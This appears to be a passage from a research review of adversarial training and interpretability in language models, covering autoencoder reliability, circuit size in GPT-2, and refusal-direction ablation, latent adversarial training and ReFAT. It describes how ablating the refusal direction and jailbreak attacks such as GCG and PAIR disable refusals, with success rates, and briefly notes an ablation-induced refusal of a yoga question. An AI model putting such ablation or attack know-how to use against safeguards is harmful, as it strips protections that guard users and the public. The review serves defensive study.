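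The lower reconstruction error is ambiguous in the same way as Gorton and Lewis's result for image networks, since the robust model's activations may just vary along fewer directions. Elimadi measured this variation without an autoencoder, by ranking the directions from most to least variable and fitting a curve to how quickly the variation fell. The variation fell faster in every robust model than in the standard one, and the fall became steeper as robustness increased. Elimadi takes this as evidence that the simplification is not an artefact of the autoencoders. That seems right, but the steeper fall also suggests that the robust activations are easier to compress, which could be true without cleaner features.

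### What autoencoder scores don't guarantee

The difference in reconstruction error is probably real. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) compared the usual quality scores for sparse autoencoders and found reconstruction error the steadiest. Two of the other scores sometimes got worse as the autoencoders trained longer.

But an autoencoder can have a low error without finding the model's features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) mixed 3,200 known features into 100 dimensions and trained several types of autoencoder on the result. BatchTopK, the type Elimadi used, explained about 67% of the variation but recovered only three of the 3,200 features. A related type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them. In a more realistic version, where some features were much more common than others, BatchTopK recovered fewer than a tenth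 of the features, nearly all of them common. Elimadi used the same method on both models, so comparing them is still informative, but the 1,196 and 1,612 "features" may not be the units that either model computes with.

Autoencoder features can also change when the input barely does. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) let an attacker replace or add a single word fragment in a prompt, and only about 20–30% of the most active features stayed the same. Even replacing one word with a synonym, with no attacker involved, changed about 30% of the most active features.

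Li and colleagues also checked whether the language model's activations had changed as much. They trained linear probes to detect one broad property per dataset, such as whether a prompt was harmful. The attacks raised the harmfulness probes' miss rate by at most 2.3 percentage points, and the other probes' by at most 4.5. Much of the instability seems to come from the autoencoder, although a probe for one broad property could miss finer changes in the model. If the autoencoder is the main source, making the language model robust may do little to protect a monitor that reads autoencoder features. Elimadi didn't attack the autoencoders, so we don't know whether those trained on the robust model were any steadier.

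### How to measure a circuit

A circuit can run through the whole model, while an autoencoder covers one layer. To find circuits, Elimadi used a method from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) that treats the model as a graph. GPT-2 Small's 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs each add their output to the residual stream, where all later components can use it as input, so the graph has 32,491 connections.

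Activation patching tests a single connection between two components. The researcher runs the model on the original sentence, but replaces the sender's input to the receiver with what the sender would have produced on a corrupted sentence. In Elimadi's corrupted sentences, the two names are swapped, so the right answer becomes "John". If the patch lowers the score for "Mary", the connection matters.

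Testing every connection this way is slow. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimated all the effects at once from gradients:

> estimated effect on the loss = (sender's corrupted output − sender's original output) · gradient of the loss at the receiver's input

The loss is the task score with its sign reversed. If the corrupted sentence changes a sender's output from 2 to 5 and the gradient is 0.1, patching this connection is estimated to raise the loss by 0.3. The estimate can be badly wrong when the gradient is flat at the original sentence but steep nearby. Hanna and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the gradient over several points between the corrupted and original inputs. Elimadi used five points.

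To test a circuit of 1,000 connections, Elimadi kept the 1,000 with the largest estimated effects, gave all the others their corrupted values, and measured the score again. The paper defines faithfulness as follows:

> faithfulness = (circuit's score − corrupted score) / (full model's score − corrupted score)

Suppose the full model scores 4. On the corrupted sentence it prefers "John" about as strongly, so the corrupted score is −4. A circuit that scores 2.8 then has a faithfulness of 6.8/8, or 85%.

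### Smaller circuits only at high faithfulness

Elimadi tested circuits at fixed sizes, each roughly double the previous one. The table gives the smallest size that reached each level of faithfulness. The percentages in the first column are perturbation budgets, and an asterisk marks the two models that failed the check for false robustness.

| Model | Features active on the task | Connections for 85% | For 90% | For 95% |
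|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1,601 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| 5%, α = 0.2* | 1,483 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 7.5%, α = 0.2* | 1,408 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10%, α = 0.2 | 1,371 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 5%, α = 0.5 | 1,370 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 7.5%, α = 0.5 | 1,266 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10%, α = 0.5 (main comparison) | 1,182 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Standard, second corpus | 1,549 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
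| 10%, α = 0.5, second corpus | 1,126 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The feature counts for the first seven models are averages over three autoencoders, so they differ slightly from the figures above. The second corpus was FineWeb, another collection of web text.

In the main comparison, the standard model needed fewer connections at low faithfulness, reaching 70% with 512 where the robust model needed 1,000. The two models needed the same number to reach 85%. At 90% the robust model needed a quarter as many as the standard one, and at 95% an eighth as many. The standard model's circuit for 95% contained about half of all the connections in the model. Elimadi also measured the area under the curve of faithfulness against the logarithm of circuit size. The area was 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the robust one, which is a small difference because the maximum is about 10.4.

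All six robust models had smaller circuits than the standard one at 90% and 95%, so the result is unlikely to be a fluke of one robust model. However, all six are compared with the same standard model, and Elimadi didn't repeat that model's training with another random seed. The second corpus helps by providing another standard model, which also needed 4,000 connections for 90%, but only 8,000 for 95%. Each circuit comes from a single run on 200 sentences, with no estimate of how much its size would vary on other sentences.

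The ratios also make the difference look larger than it is. With 1,000 connections, faithfulness was 91% in the robust model and 87% in the standard one. The standard model's faithfulness then rose so slowly that it needed 4,000 connections to reach 90%. The robust model first passed 95% with 2,000 connections, when its faithfulness was 97%, but it fell to 92% with 4,000 before rising to 98% with 8,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as it grew, the robust model would need 8,000 connections and the standard model 16,000.

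Elimadi may also have miscalculated faithfulness. A circuit with one, two or four connections is almost entirely corrupted, so its faithfulness should be close to 0 by the paper's formula, but the published values are about −0.97 in both models. Elimadi suggests that negative values come from connections that hurt the score, but dividing the corrupted score by the full model's score without first subtracting the corrupted score would also give −1 (−4/4 in the example above). If Elimadi did this, applying the stated formula to the published values would mean that the standard model needs fewer connections at the 85% threshold (512 against 1,000), the models tie at 90%, and the robust model needs fewer at 95% (1,000 against about 8,000). The overall pattern would remain, but the robust model's advantage would begin at a higher threshold.

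### Why fewer features can leave a circuit just as large

Suppose a model has a feature that marks "John" as repeated. One attention head could write it, or ten heads could each write a tenth of it. An autoencoder would find one feature in both cases, but the ten-head version needs about ten times as many connections to compute it. One head can also write several features through the same connection, so the connection can remain after some of those features are removed.

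Models can also contain backup components. In GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues found attention heads that copy the right name only when researchers disable the heads that normally do so. Elimadi searched for such backups in both models, but the resulting circuits had only 10 to 14 components and fell far short of 85% faithfulness, so the search doesn't settle whether one model had more redundancy than the other.

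One possible reason for the crossover is that adversarial training removes many weak contributions but leaves the main mechanism about the same size. That would explain why the standard model needs thousands of extra connections to approach full faithfulness, and why the two models need nearly the same number of features to reach half the score. Elimadi didn't test this explanation directly, but Chalasani and colleagues proved something similar for small weights in one-layer networks.

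The circuits may instead be equally large in both models, with the search working better on the robust one. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that most of the error in attribution patching comes from curvature in the rest of the network, which makes the real effect of a change differ from the straight-line estimate. Adversarial training may reduce this curvature. The gap between the one-step and ten-step attacks was 0.04 in the robust model and 0.91 in the standard one, which suggests that the robust model's loss is closer to a straight line, at least for small changes to the word vectors. Gradients might then rank its connections more accurately, so the search would find a smaller circuit. Researchers could check this by using activation patching to measure a sample of connections in both models. The robust model would be easier to study with this tool under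 either explanation, but its mechanism would be simpler only if its circuits are actually smaller.

### What the thresholds mean for an auditor

Adversarial training helps here only if an auditor wants a nearly complete account of the behaviour, for example to rule out a second route to it. For a rough account, such as which heads detect the repeated name, it offers no benefit and might mean a slightly larger circuit. Even for the auditor it helps, 2,000 connections are far too many to inspect by hand. Faithfulness is an average over ordinary sentences, so a circuit at 95% could still omit a part that acts only on a rare trigger, which is what someone looking for a backdoor would most want to find.

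The thresholds depend on the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) showed that the score of a known circuit for the name task changes substantially depending on how researchers disable the rest of the model. For instance, they can cut whole components or single connections, and substitute average values or values from another sentence. Elimadi used one combination of these choices, and another might change the point at which the robust model does better.

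Elimadi's second task gives only weak support. The model is given "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and should continue with a number above 41. The score is the probability of valid years minus the probability of invalid ones. The robust model scored 0.44 and the standard model 0.67. The robust model needed 2,000 connections for 95% faithfulness, compared with 8,000 for the standard model, but both reached 90% with 256. Because the robust model was worse at the task, its smaller circuit may reflect a weaker behaviour, and Elimadi doesn't count this as evidence for the main claim. The remaining evidence comes from one small model and one task on which the two versions were well matched, and that task is unrelated to safety.

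### Larger and chat-trained models

No comparable test of circuit size in a robust and a standard chat model seems to exist. One obstacle is that such a test needs matched pairs of prompts. Swapping two names in a prompt changes the answer and almost nothing else, but a harmful request and a harmless one usually differ in many ways. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that matched pairs are feasible for template tasks but much harder to construct for natural or multi-step behaviour.

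In the nearest larger comparison, *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests, but didn't use adversarial training. Their three methods were imitating example answers, imitating answers that include reasoning, and learning to prefer good answers over bad ones. They then patched activations between harmful and harmless prompts to find which components affected refusal.

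In Llama-3.1-8B, one attention head had the largest effect after plain imitation, while preference training spread the effect over many MLPs. In one test, 1.2% of harmful prompts succeeded on the preference-trained version, compared with 34.3% after plain imitation. These results only hint that a chat model can become harder to attack while its refusals come to depend on more parts, because the preference method used different training examples and Nguyen and colleagues didn't measure how large a circuit had to be to reach a given faithfulness.

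*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) swaps late-layer activations between a safety-trained model and the same model after further training on harmless data. The signal for refusal remained after the extra training, but a stronger signal for compliance overrode it. The same swap between a standard and an adversarially trained chat model could locate the layers where adversarial training changes refusal. The closest experiment so far is *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025), which compares versions of Llama-2-7B-chat with and without latent adversarial training, but examines the refusal direction instead of circuits.

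## What training on perturbed activations does to the refusal direction

The Llama 2 experiment removes one direction from the activations of three versions of a chat model and measures how often each still refuses. The results are hard to interpret without knowing what this direction does in an ordinary chat model and what each kind of training changes.

### One direction with a large effect

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions at many places in the model, and kept the one difference vector that had the most effect on refusal and the fewest side effects.

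To test what the vector does, they used directional ablation. If r is the vector scaled to length 1 and x is an activation, then:

> x′ = x − r(r·x)

Here r·x is the component of x along r. With r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (5, 0), r·x is 3, so x′ = (5 − 1.8, 0 − 2.4) = (3.2, −2.4). The part of x perpendicular to r is unchanged.

The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and often gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. When Arditi and colleagues added it to Gemma 7B and asked for three health benefits of yoga, the model refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

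If the model still writes sensible text after ablation, a low refusal rate suggests that refusal depended heavily on the removed direction. As with removing a probe's direction, a high rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean either that refusal did not depend heavily on that direction or that the researcher removed the wrong one.

The rate of harmful answers can also depend on settings unrelated to training, such as the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message). With the direction removed, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 22.6% of test requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, the figures were 79.2% and 74.8%. Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, but Arditi and colleagues found signs that its wording doesn't fully explain the difference.

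### Several directions, or a cone

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions with gradient descent instead of subtracting averages (the "difference of means"). The search favoured vectors that control refusal without changing answers to harmless requests. In all seven models where they measured side effects, removing the vector they found lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, less than removing the difference of means did. Llama 3 8B scored 52.8 normally, 51.0 without the gradient-found direction and 48.7 without the difference of means. The difference of means therefore seems to include some information that has little to do with refusal.

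They also found cones of directions that control refusal. A cone contains every combination of a few basis vectors with non-negative weights. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although the weakest directions had less effect in higher-dimensional cones. Larger Qwen 2.5 models supported higher-dimensional cones than smaller ones.

The basis vectors of a cone are at right angles, but they aren't necessarily separate mechanisms. Removing one in an early layer can change what later layers compute and so weaken another. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that can each be removed without changing the strength of the others at any layer, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions at once disabled more refusals, and removing four or more disabled more than removing the difference of means did. This is good evidence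 that refusal has more than one mechanism, though the search optimised every direction towards the same target answers, which may have limited the variety of directions it found.

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate refusal directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond a model's abilities. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two categories' directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any of them still had much the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mostly changed how it worded the refusal. After they removed the direction for safety refusals, the model still refused about 30–50% of the incomplete, ambiguous or unsupported requests.

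The difference-of-means direction strongly controls safety refusals, but other directions also control them, and it captures some things unrelated to refusal. Adversarial training could change how many directions refusal depends on, or just how well a difference of means finds the most important one.

### Attacking the embeddings

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, adapted the min-max recipe to chat models. Each training example consists of a harmful request, a refusal and a harmful answer. The attacker adds a small vector to the embedding of every word fragment in the request, and adjusts these vectors over ten gradient steps to make the harmful answer more likely. For Llama 2 7B, each vector could be at most 5% as long as the average embedding. The model then takes a training step on this loss:

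> loss = −log P(refusal | attacked request) + log P(harmful answer | attacked request) − log P(good reply | ordinary request)

The first term pushes the model towards the refusal, the second pushes it away from the harmful answer, and the third keeps it useful. Without the third term, a model can learn to refuse everything. The first two terms also have cut-offs, so they stop pushing once the model has learned to refuse and avoid the harmful answer.

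Xhonneux and colleagues found that training on altered embeddings helped five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters resist attacks written in text, even though an altered embedding usually matches no real word. The training also took about 299 times less computation than R2D2, an earlier method that searches for real text attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) uses a simplified transformer with linear attention to analyse why the protection carries over to text.

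### Attacking a hidden layer

Latent adversarial training moves the attack deeper. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the model into f, the layers up to the attacked one, and g, the layers after it:

> minimise over θ: the sum over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

In Llama 2 7B, they attacked the residual stream at layer 4 of 32. Their attack was untargeted, so it made the desired reply less likely without aiming for any particular bad one. They reasoned that hidden layers represent more abstract concepts than the input does, so an attacker who perturbs them might trigger a failure without finding the text that causes it.

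Casper and colleagues also trained models with random perturbations of the same size, to separate the effect of the attack from that of noise. Latent training usually gave the best balance between ordinary performance and robustness, but the results depended on the layer, and in some runs all three kinds of training strengthened a planted backdoor. They weren't trying to protect the model from someone who can edit its activations. Directional ablation is such an edit, so a model that fails an ablation test may still do what they intended.

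*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses an attack that pushes the model towards harmful answers. The attack perturbs activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, with a separate budget for each layer, and only at the token positions of the request. It minimises the model's refusal loss with the labels swapped, so that the harmful answer counts as correct. The model then learns to refuse despite the perturbations. Extra training on harmless conversations, or a penalty for drifting from the original model, limits the side effects.

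Sheshadri and colleagues combined this with attacks on the embeddings. On Llama 3 8B, an attack that writes the start of the model's reply succeeded 49% of the time against the original model, 14% after ordinary refusal training and 7% after the combined adversarial training. For attacks that append an optimised string to the request, the rates were 20%, 4% and 1%. The targeted method is therefore a reasonable defence against text attacks, but these rates don't measure what it did to the refusal direction.

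### Recent variants and the choice of layer

Later work keeps much of this design. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), which uses latent training as a baseline, attacks the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24 with 16 gradient steps. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds some real text attacks to the embedding attacks. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) drops the fixed target answer to cover a wider range of behaviour. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), the attacker alters the weights of early layers instead of adding a separate perturbation to each example. That paper reports only brief, informal tests of this attack alone.

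In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence on where to place the defence. They froze the model and used latent attacks to train only a small correction to the activations at one layer. They tested it on language models that classify text, such as film reviews, while an attacker appends a misleading string. In Pythia-1.4B, a correction in an early or middle layer worked much better than one in a late layer. They suggest that by the last layers the perturbation has spread too far for a small correction to remove it.

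The number of corrected positions also mattered. Correcting only the last word fragment left the optimised attack with a 61% success rate, and correcting the last 20 reduced this to 26%. He and colleagues proved that when only the last position is corrected, attention can carry the perturbation to it from the uncorrected positions.

This fits Casper and colleagues' choice of layer 4, but a frozen classifier with one small correction is quite different from a chat model whose weights are adjusted throughout. Casper and colleagues also varied the layer they attacked, whereas He and colleagues varied the layer they corrected. For chat models, the best layer still has to be found by trial and error.

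### Three versions of Llama 2

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B-chat with two versions they had trained further, one with attacks on the embeddings and one with attacks on layer 4. They trained both using Casper and colleagues' code, so the embedding-attack version does not follow Xhonneux and colleagues' method, which uses explicit refusals and harmful answers.

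The researchers found each version's refusal direction from 100 pairs of prompts, using activations at the last position of layer 14. A typical pair was a request for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities and a request for three health tips. They then removed the direction and gave the model 520 harmful requests, 420 from a public dataset and 100 written by GPT-4. Layer 14 gave the most effective direction in all three versions, which suggests that latent training had not moved refusal to a different part of the network.

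They also applied singular value decomposition (SVD) to the differences between the paired activations. SVD finds the direction that accounts for the most variation in the differences, then the next most important direction at right angles to it, and so on. The table shows the share of the variation that each of the first two directions accounts for, and the percentage of requests that each model still refused after ablation.

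| | Standard | Embedding-trained | Latent-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component | 49.4% | 43.8% | 54% |
| Second component | 4.8% | 4.8% | 20% |
| First two together | 54% | 49% | 74% |
| Refusals without the model's own direction | 20.4% | 38.1% | 16.9% |
| Refusals without the standard model's direction | 20.4% | 24.0% | 25.8% |
| Refusals without the latent-trained model's direction | 10.8% | 13.7% | 16.9% |

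Abbas and colleagues concluded that latent training concentrates refusal so that a single vector captures it better, and that it leaves the model more vulnerable to the removal of its own refusal direction. They had expected the training to spread refusal over more directions.

The variance shares only partly support this. Most of the rise from 54% to 74% comes from the second component, which went from about 5% to 20%, while the first rose by only about five points. The differences became more two-dimensional, so removing one direction still leaves the variation along the other.

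The 3.5-percentage-point difference in vulnerability between the standard and latent-trained models could be due to chance. Its standard error is about 2.4 points, so z is about 1.4, and a difference at least that large in either direction would occur about 15% of the time if the true rates were equal. All the models received the same 520 requests, so a request-by-request comparison might be more sensitive, but the paper gives only totals. The embedding-trained model's higher rate is very unlikely to be due to chance, with a z of about 6.4.

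Embedding-space training lowered the first component's share and left more refusals after ablation, while latent training raised the share and left about the same number of refusals or slightly fewer. Adversarial training therefore sharpened the refusal direction in only one of the two models.

### What the exchanged directions reveal

Refusal in the embedding-trained model still depended heavily on a single direction, but the model's own difference of means was a poor estimate of it. When Abbas and colleagues removed the standard model's direction instead, refusals fell to 24%, and with the latent-trained model's direction they fell to 14%. The 38% therefore doesn't show that embedding-space training gave the model other ways to refuse. This kind of training seems to have made the direction harder to find, more than it made refusal harder to disable.

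The latent-trained model's direction was the most effective in all three models. In the standard model, the refusal rate was 11% after removing this direction, compared with 20% after removing the standard model's own direction (z about 4.3). This is the best evidence in the experiment that latent training helps interpretability, because it suggests researchers could use a latent-trained copy to find a better refusal direction for the original model.

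When the same direction is ablated from all three models, the latent-trained model refuses most often. It refuses 5 points more often than the standard model with one shared direction and 6 points more often with the other (z about 2.1 and 2.9). So it may have been slightly more robust to ablation in general, but also have yielded the most effective direction for attacking it. That would explain why the two models' results are so close when each has its own direction ablated.

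Gaps in the experiment limit these conclusions. Abbas and colleagues don't report refusal rates before ablation, so we can't tell how much ablation reduced each model's refusals. Garbled replies also don't count as refusals, and the latent-trained model gave unusually many invalid replies when they used directions from layers 2 to 4. If its layer-14 direction also garbled the models' replies, part of that direction's apparent advantage would come from the garbling and not from a better estimate of refusal.

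There is also only one training run of each kind, and no copy of the model had the same extra training without attacks. Nguyen and colleagues found that, in all three models they studied, three ordinary training methods each moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and the resulting directions also differed from one another. Some of the changes in Llama 2 could likewise come from the extra training data. Casper and colleagues' random-perturbation control would have helped here.

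### More concentrated but less separable

Abbas and colleagues also plotted the activations for harmful and harmless prompts at layers 1, 2, 8 and 20. The two groups looked less separable in the latent-trained model than in the others. This is compatible with the finding that the refusal signal became more concentrated, because separability and concentration are different properties.

Concentration depends on how much of the difference between paired prompts lies along the main direction, while separability depends on how far apart the two groups are relative to the spread within each. If we pair the prompts at random, the average squared difference along any direction is the squared gap between the group averages plus twice the variance within a group.

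Suppose that in a standard model the groups are 4 units apart along the main direction, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the variances in all the other directions add up to 9. The main direction then accounts for 16 + 2 = 18 units of squared difference and the others also account for 18, so the main direction's share is 50%. Now suppose training reduces the gap to 3, raises the standard deviation along the main direction to 1.5 and halves the other variances to 4.5. The main direction now accounts for 9 + 4.5 = 13.5 units and the others for 9, so its share rises to 60%. But the gap has shrunk from four standard deviations to two, so if the scores follow a bell curve, a probe's AUROC along that direction falls from about 0.998 to 0.92.

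These numbers are invented, and we don't know whether latent training works this way. The plots also leave out layer 14, where the refusal direction came from, so the results might describe different layers. Each plot shows only the two directions in which the activations vary most, which may not be the ones that best separate harmful from harmless prompts. Training a probe at every layer of all three models would help show whether the groups became harder to tell apart.

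The variance shares are also ambiguous, because the paper doesn't specify whether the software subtracted the average difference before the SVD. If the SVD used the raw differences, the first component mostly reflects the gap between the two averages, which is the refusal direction itself. If the software subtracted the average first, as many SVD-based tools do, the components describe how the pairs vary around that gap, and a larger share would be little evidence about refusal.

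### Why a direction that is easy to find is easy to remove

Ablation works only as well as the estimate of the direction. Suppose refusal really depends on a direction u and a researcher removes r instead, with both of length 1. The part of the refusal signal that remains along u is:

> share remaining = 1 − (r·u)²

If the difference of means r has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the refusal direction u, removing r leaves only 2% of the signal along u. At a similarity of 0.9 it leaves 19%, and at 0.7 it leaves 51%. Training that makes r a more accurate estimate of u therefore helps people delete refusal as much as it helps them study it.

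A blurred refusal direction impairs a monitor that only reads r·x less than it impairs ablation. At a cosine similarity of 0.7, the monitor still picks up 70% of the signal, along with unrelated variation that could cause false alarms. A model's refusal could therefore, in principle, be fairly hard to disable with a simple ablation and still readable enough to monitor.

A poor estimate of the refusal direction probably isn't mainly due to using too few prompts. *AnchorRep* (2026) recomputed the direction in Llama 3 8B with different random seeds, with 5 to 30 prompts and with other refusal templates. Directions from repeated runs of the same procedure had a cosine similarity of about 0.995, and the similarity stayed at 0.94 or above when only one setting changed. The lowest similarity between any two versions was 0.85. If the embedding-trained Llama 2 is similar, its difference of means missed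 the best direction for a systematic reason that more prompts of the same kind wouldn't fix. One possible reason is that the harmful and harmless prompts also differed in topic and style.

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, found a cause of concentration that doesn't involve attacks at all. He studied OLMo 2 1B, a small open chat model, and measured concentration by stable rank:

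> stable rank = total squared size of the differences / squared size along their largest direction

Each difference here is a harmful activation minus the average harmless activation. The stable rank of these differences is 1 when they all lie along one line, and it grows as they spread out. Most refusals start with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry", so training on them pushes the activations for many requests in the same direction. Labunets proved that the stable rank of the first-word targets is 1 divided by the frequency of the most common first word. For example, it is 1 if every refusal starts with "I" and 4 if refusals are split equally among four first words.

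To test this, he trained copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, with between 1 and 16 different openings. He compared the copies once each refused about 60% of the time. With more varied openings, the stable rank was higher and ablation removed fewer refusals.

The Llama 2 results fit this pattern. If the SVD used raw differences, the stable rank is 1 divided by the first component's share, which gives about 1.9 for the latent-trained model, 2.0 for the standard one and 2.3 for the embedding-trained one. Refusals after ablation rise in the same order. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and Labunets used no adversarial training. Still, his result suggests that the wording of the training replies could matter as much as the attack. Xhonneux and colleagues used the refusal "Sorry, I can't do that" for every harmful request, which should concentrate refusal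 whatever the attacker does. Nobody seems to have varied the refusals and the attack separately.

Some defenders now want the refusal direction to be hard to isolate. *INSEP* (2026) proposes making it inseparable to protect against people who strip refusals from open models. This could also make the direction less useful to auditors.

### Newer models

No one seems to have directly replicated the Llama 2 experiment on a newer model. The closest evidence is in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026), which measures how often models give harmful answers after ablation of a direction found either by difference of means or by gradients.

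| Model | Harmful answers, difference of means removed | Harmful answers, gradient-found direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 66.5% | 63.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, latent-trained | 7.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.0% | 93.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, latent-trained | 51.5% | 23.5% |

Here latent training made refusal much harder to disable in both models, whereas Abbas and colleagues found no clear change. The protection varied widely between models, with average rates of 46.8% and 0.3% in the other two latent-trained models. Across all four, latent training was the weakest of the defences the paper compares with its own method.

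The outcome measure may explain part of the disagreement. Abbas and colleagues counted refusals, while *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* counts harmful answers, so a model that produces nonsense after ablation looks vulnerable in the first experiment and safe in the second. Differences in training may also contribute, since Abbas and colleagues used the untargeted attack at one early layer and most later work uses targeted attacks at several. The latent attacks may not account for the whole reduction in harmful answers. On Llama 2 7B, a baseline called augmented RT (refusal training) reduced harmful answers to 3.8% on average, about as well as latent training did at 5.0%.

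The newer results agree with one of the older ones. In the standard models, the difference of means and the gradient search found about equally effective directions. In both latent-trained Llama models, the difference of means was more effective. We would expect this if latent training had made the difference of means a better estimate of what refusal depends on. Another possible explanation is that the gradient search works less well on a model trained to resist gradient attacks.

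Comparing models by ablation is also unreliable because ablation sets the activation's component along r to zero, which works as intended only if zero is a normal value for that model. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), which trains a model to refuse with its refusal direction removed, reports that activations for harmless prompts are not centred near zero along this direction in Llama 3 8B, though they are much closer to it in Gemma 2B. In Llama 3, ablation may therefore leave the model refusing or push its activations outside their normal range. A fairer comparison would set the component to each model's own average for harmless prompts, and report refusals, harmful answers and garbled text separately.

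## Training a model to refuse with its refusal direction removed

If text attacks work by suppressing the refusal direction, a defender may not need to search for attacks. The defender can instead remove the direction during training and teach the model to refuse without it. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, by Yu, Do and colleagues, introduced this form of adversarial training as ReFAT. Removing the direction, which is called directional ablation, replaces the gradient search for a harmful perturbation.

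### Do different attacks suppress the same direction?

Yu and colleagues tested four attacks on Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, using 400 harmful requests. GCG appends an optimised string to the request, PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite it, AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and HumanJailbreaks uses templates written by people. For successful attacks, the researchers measured how far the average activation moved from the original requests to the attacked versions. All four attacks moved it against the refusal direction much more than a random baseline would predict.

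They then ran the attacked prompts again while holding the component along the refusal direction at its average for the original requests. This stopped nearly all the attacks. But adding the refusal direction makes chat models refuse harmless requests too, so restoring it might block an attack that worked in some other way. Yu and colleagues report that Llama 3's score on a conversation test fell only from 7.24 to 7.07, which would mean the model still answered ordinary questions. However, they label this result as ablation in their table, so it may come from removing the direction instead of restoring it.

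*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, by Coalson and Hong, tests an attack that reverses the order of a request's words. In a version of Gemma 2 9B with extra refusal training, the attack reduced activation along the refusal direction by 96.4% and succeeded 82% of the time. Restoring the direction cut the success rate to 0%, while adding a random vector of the same length, as a control, left it at 80%.

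Yu and colleagues also argue that removing the refusal direction approximates the worst perturbation an attacker could make. When they compared refusal directions with 99 random vectors, those from the last few layers ranked near the top. But random vectors are a weak baseline in a space of thousands of dimensions, and a gradient search would probably find a more damaging perturbation. ReFAT therefore trains against one plausible attack, which may not be the strongest within a given perturbation budget.

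### The ReFAT training loop

The loop has four steps:

1. Every four training steps, compute the difference of means at each layer from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests.
2. When training on harmful requests, remove these directions half of the time, in roughly the last three-quarters of the layers.
3. Train the model to refuse the harmful requests, with or without the directions.
4. Train it to answer harmless requests helpfully, with nothing removed.

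With a removal probability of p = 0.5, the loss is:

> loss = −p · log P(refusal | harmful request, directions removed) − (1 − p) · log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

The directions must be recomputed because changing the weights changes the activations. The method needs no extra backward passes, and Yu and colleagues estimate that it takes about a tenth as many passes through the model as embedding-space or latent adversarial training. In normal use, the trained model runs with no direction removed.

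The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded before and after ReFAT. The last row gives the rate after training on the same data without removing any directions.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 27.1 → 13.3 | 63.5 → 16.6 | 61.4 → 11.6 |
| PAIR | 29.9 → 11.5 | 69.7 → 21.8 | 38.4 → 8.8 |
| AutoDAN | 2.1 → 0.9 | 77.4 → 28.5 | 13.0 → 6.5 |
| HumanJailbreaks | 7.1 → 5.5 | 72.9 → 6.5 | 26.2 → 9.9 |
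| Refusal direction removed | 53.3 → 10.4 | 85.6 → 21.1 | 92.8 → 18.8 |
| Refusal direction removed, ordinary refusal training | 53.3 → 50.8 | 85.6 → 70.0 | 92.8 → 44.2 |

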